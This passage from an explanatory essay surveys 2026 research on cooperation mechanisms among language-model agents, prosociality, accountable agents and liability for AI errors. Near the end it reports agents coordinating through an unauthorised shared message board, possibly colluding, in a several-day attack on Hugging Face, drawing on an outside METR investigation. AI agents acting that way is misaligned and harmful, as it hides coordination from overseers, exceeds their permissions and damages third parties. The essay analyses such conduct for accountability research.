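| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, fuller reputation records, mediation and contracts can all sustain cooperation in equilibrium. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the models faced an assurance problem, and some mechanisms helped them with it much more than others. Under the reputation mechanism, they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Reputation also worked better when the game was likely to end sooner, the opposite of what the theory predicts. So the models did not simply carry out the calculations that justify these mechanisms, although in their written reasoning they mostly cited their own payoffs and equilibrium play, and almost never mentioned conforming to a social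 norm.

The ranking may also depend on the setting. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) had 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 trade three goods for 200 rounds. With mediation, the agents earned 29 percent more in total than with communication alone. Contracts did badly, apparently because agents had to propose, review and sign each one. The agents completed 2,717 trades under contracts and 8,330 under mediation. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, with one model, so this is weak evidence about which mechanism is better, but it suggests that enforcement can be too cumbersome to use.

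### What contracts leave out

Even a contract that is easy to use can't cover everything. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two firms whose AI agents develop software together. A contract can stop an agent from contributing nothing, but the firms can't observe how much effort each agent makes.

Suppose two agents each choose between high and low effort. High effort uses 3 more of an agent's points than low effort and brings both agents 2.5 points each. An agent that chooses high effort therefore loses 0.5 points overall, so self-interested agents don't choose it. But if both chose it, each would gain 5 points, use 3, and end up 2 points better off.

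Huang and colleagues call an agent *prosocial* if it maximizes its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff of everyone involved. In the example, high effort lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the total by 2, so a prosocial agent makes the effort when λ is above 0.25.

Huang and colleagues prove that if a mechanism leaves some chance of a situation in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium, self-interested agents will, on average, do worse than they could. Such situations can arise when a contract has to treat several cases the same way even though they call for different actions. Much of the conclusion is already contained in this condition, so the result's importance depends on how often the condition holds. They acknowledge that it fails if a contract can cover every contingency or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. If the firms could measure effort, for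 instance, a bonus of 0.6 points would be enough. The preprint says that no "realistic" mechanism can remove the loss, while the conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* says no "common" one can, which seems the safer claim.

Huang and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models managed a shared resource. Prosocial agents earned more together and overused the resource less than selfish ones, whatever kind of contract they had. According to Ng and Shen, the researchers made agents prosocial by instructing them to maximise the group's welfare, so the group's better results are not very surprising. The more useful finding is that prosociality improved on what contracts had achieved. Huang and colleagues warn that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones, so partners would need some way to verify that an agent is prosocial.

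Prosociality in this sense is a form of care. An accountable agent might instead make the same effort because it could not justify its idleness to a partner who had done her share. Like Mohseni's model of humans and AI, this model has no separate term for that reason.

### Agents that give an account of themselves

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, want software agents to take part in accountability themselves, instead of only leaving logs for people to inspect. They surveyed how researchers in politics, health care, business and computing use the term. Their proposal has four main elements:

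- **Who answers to whom.** One party gives an account, and another has the power to demand it.
- **For what.** The demand covers an agreed range of tasks and an acceptable standard. A taxi driver who said the trip would take 20 to 30 minutes need not explain why it took 25.
- **With what record.** The agent keeps a *trace* of what it knew at each decision, which options it considered, why it chose one and what happened.
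- **With what remedy.** The party that demanded the account may require the agent to put the failure right, compensate someone, accept a sanction or change how it works.

A written contract can help settle what an agent has to answer for. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats a contract between language-model agents as a record that they all sign off on, so that an outside authority knows what they agreed to and can intervene correctly.

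Cranefield and Oren illustrate the process with a fictional earthquake. A robot carrying supplies makes way for a rescue robot, takes another route and meets an obstacle missing from its map. The supplies come hours late, and the wounded people waiting for them get worse. The human operator asks why the robot didn't request a new aerial survey. It replies that its rules allow a request only if its map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum age to one hour for all the robots and sends a large drone with the supplies.

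The operator also postpones the drones' maintenance so they can survey more often. When several of them stop working a few days later, a supervisor calls the operator to account for not consulting a technician.

Nobody has yet built agents that can do all this, which Cranefield and Oren present as a research programme. An agent has to decide what to record before it knows what people will ask. It has to shorten the record for a busy person without leaving out what matters. It also needs a standard of good practice, because otherwise it could blame every failure on bad luck. If every inquiry ends in a new rule, the agents may eventually spend more time following procedures than making deliveries.

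### Functional answerability and Darwall's requirements

Such an agent would be answerable in a functional sense, because it would keep records, reply to questions and carry out remedies. To be accountable in Darwall's sense, it must also be able to treat someone's authority to make a demand as its reason for complying, hold itself to that demand and distinguish authority from force.

Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to prioritize the goals it is accountable for, because it wants to avoid sanctions. Ada has the same kind of reason. An agent could explain every late delivery honestly and in detail and still see the questions only as an unavoidable part of doing business.

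The operator's response is also close to what Strawson called the objective attitude, because an operator who corrects a rule in every robot is repairing equipment. If the baker could rewrite Tom's habits overnight, he wouldn't have to wait for Tom to see that what he did was wrong.

In the earthquake story, accountability also runs only upwards. The robots answer to the operator, who answers to a supervisor, but no drone calls the operator to account for neglecting its maintenance. Cranefield and Oren do want agents that can demand accounts as well as give them. If Darwall is right about what demands presuppose, a company that makes a genuine demand of an agent can't deny the agent all standing to complain. A company that refuses this standing is managing the agent rather than holding it accountable, however well the agent explains itself.

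Whether an artificial agent could meet Darwall's requirements is an open question. An agent would do much of what he describes if it behaved like the accountable one in the table of tests, resisted robbers and protested when others broke their word. Anyone who thinks being accountable means responding to claims in the right way could accept such an agent as accountable. Others would say that a partner must also be able to feel guilt, and no pattern of payments would satisfy them. Darwall treats guilt as blame directed at oneself, which is partly a judgement, so his account doesn't clearly support either side.

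### Partners with nothing to lose

Codreanu (2026) raises a more practical objection to treating current systems as partners. In *Cooperation After the Algorithm*, she argues that people who feel they are cooperating with one are under an illusion, because the system bears no liability and loses nothing when it is wrong. Her example is the American court case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a lawyer relied on material that a language model had made up, and only the lawyer faced consequences.

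Codreanu states the condition for sensible reliance on AI as an inequality:

value of the information − cost of consulting the system − residual liability > 0.

*Residual liability* is the loss users can expect to bear themselves, which depends on the rules about who is responsible for errors. The baker's rule for relying on a miller also compared gains with losses, but Codreanu adds the cost of asking and considers who bears the losses.

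Suppose an AI system saves a lawyer $400 worth of research and takes up $100 worth of her time. It has a 1 percent chance of making an error that costs her $50,000. Her expected liability is $500, so she loses $200 on average by using the system. If the provider had to cover half of any such loss, her expected liability would fall to $250, and she would gain $50 on average.

Codreanu's answer to the objection is roughly that nobody can make the system feel responsible, but institutions can change who bears the risk, keep records that nobody can alter, name people who must answer for errors and provide a way to dispute results. The lawyer's partner would then be the system together with the organisation behind it.

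In the example, though, the payment only moves the loss between the lawyer and the provider, who together still lose $200 each time she uses the system. Sharing liability makes the arrangement worthwhile overall only if it leads someone to prevent errors. If the provider added a check that cost $50 and caught four errors in five, the expected loss would fall from $500 to $100, and the two together would gain $150. Codreanu expects better governance to reduce errors as well as share their costs, but she says her framework still needs testing in practice.

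Another reply is that a partner can be accountable without being liable. Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientist Jonathan Fox, who distinguishes soft accountability, where an institution has to answer questions, from hard accountability, where others can also sanction it or obtain compensation. An agent that owns nothing could be accountable in the soft sense. Tom was also accountable to a baker who couldn't punish him, but he had money to make up the baker's loss. An agent without property can only redo the work or leave its owner to pay.

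If agents owned property, it would also be unclear who should answer for a promise after an agent changes. The instance that made the promise may have shut down. Its successor may have the same weights but no record of the promise, or a full record but different training. Perrault and Wilder point out that repeated dealings may not sustain cooperation among agents that don't care about their continuations' reputation. Companies face a similar problem when their staff change, but the law generally still holds the company to its old contracts. The same solution could work for agents, but for now the party that lasts long enough to be held to a promise would usually be the firm that runs them.

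### Accountability that excludes outsiders

Agents that were fully accountable to one another could still be dangerous to everyone else. Gilbert's two burglars have claims on each other, but their agreement gives the shopkeeper no claim on either of them. A group of agents might likewise keep their promises to one another, explain their failures and repair their mistakes, while treating outsiders as obstacles.

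In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This account comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an outside team that worked at OpenAI for six days. The agents' motives remain disputed, and coordination alone doesn't show that they held one another to account.

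Perrault and Wilder note that some agents in the incident seemed to sacrifice their own chances of success for the group. They think it would be hard to tell from the public evidence whether these agents valued the others' success for its own sake. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators of such misbehaviour to find out whether instances colluded and whether particular training runs reinforced what they did.

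Excluding outsiders may eventually harm the group as well. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that an arrangement works only while the people and systems in it accept it as legitimate. Those who have no say in decisions that affect them tend to resist, get round the rules or withdraw. But this risk restrains a group of agents only if the group needs something the outsiders can withhold, and Mohseni argued that very capable systems might not.

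Designers working out who answers to whom therefore have to consider people who never dealt with the agent. An agent might damage the computers of a company that is not its user, its operator or a fellow agent. It could give a satisfactory account to all three without anyone having to answer to the company.
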